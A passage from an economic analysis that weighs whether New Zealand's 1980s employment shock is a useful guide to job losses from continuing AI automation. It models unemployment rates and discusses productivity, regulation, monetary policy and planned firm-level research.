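The best argument against the comparison is that New Zealand's shock ended. The government could abolish import licences only once, and a railway that had already dismissed most of its staff had few surplus workers left. Employers then created new jobs that people could do, mostly in services, and unemployment eventually fell back to its old level. If AI keeps improving, it may learn to do the new jobs too, sometimes before displaced workers have finished training for them.

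In the model of unemployment used for the 1980s, the effect of a single wave of redundancies mostly disappears within a year. If AI instead raises the monthly rate of job loss from 1% to 1.5% for as long as it keeps improving, while 15% of unemployed people still find work each month, unemployment rises from 6.25% and settles at 1.5 ÷ 16.5, or 9.1%, without any single month looking like a crisis. The rate goes higher still if AI also makes it harder to find a new job. New Zealand's worst-hit towns regained some of their lost employment largely because the national economy recovered, and towns could not count on that under continuous automation.

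Tavares gives some reasons to expect a milder outcome. She estimates that AI could add 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points a year to New Zealand's productivity growth over the next decade, which would be useful but far too little to end paid work. Higher incomes would also lead people to spend more on services they want other people to provide. And a third of workers are in exposed occupations where AI is more likely to help than replace them.

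But that third owes part of its protection to social and legal expectations about who should make a decision or take responsibility for a mistake. Governments can change some of those rules, and employers can reorganise the work around them. Rules also protected New Zealand's factory workers, and many of their jobs went within a few years of the government deciding to remove those rules. The share of workers whom AI helps therefore depends partly on policy, and it could shrink much faster than the technology improves.

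New Zealand's timing was also bad, whether through luck or policy, because the Reserve Bank was using high interest rates to fight inflation while state companies were cutting staff. An AI shock need not coincide with high interest rates. If automation lowers costs and slows inflation, a central bank could cut rates and encourage other firms to hire. But lower rates help only if the extra spending creates jobs. In September 2026 the Reserve Bank warned that growth might not bring the usual increase in employment if businesses put their money into efficiency and technology.

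The 2026 business survey should provide better evidence on which of these outcomes is more likely. MBIE and Stats NZ plan to let approved researchers, from December 2026, link its answers to other records about the same firms. Researchers could then check whether firms that adopted AI later employed fewer people than similar firms that did not, and count the jobs involved instead of the firms reporting a change.
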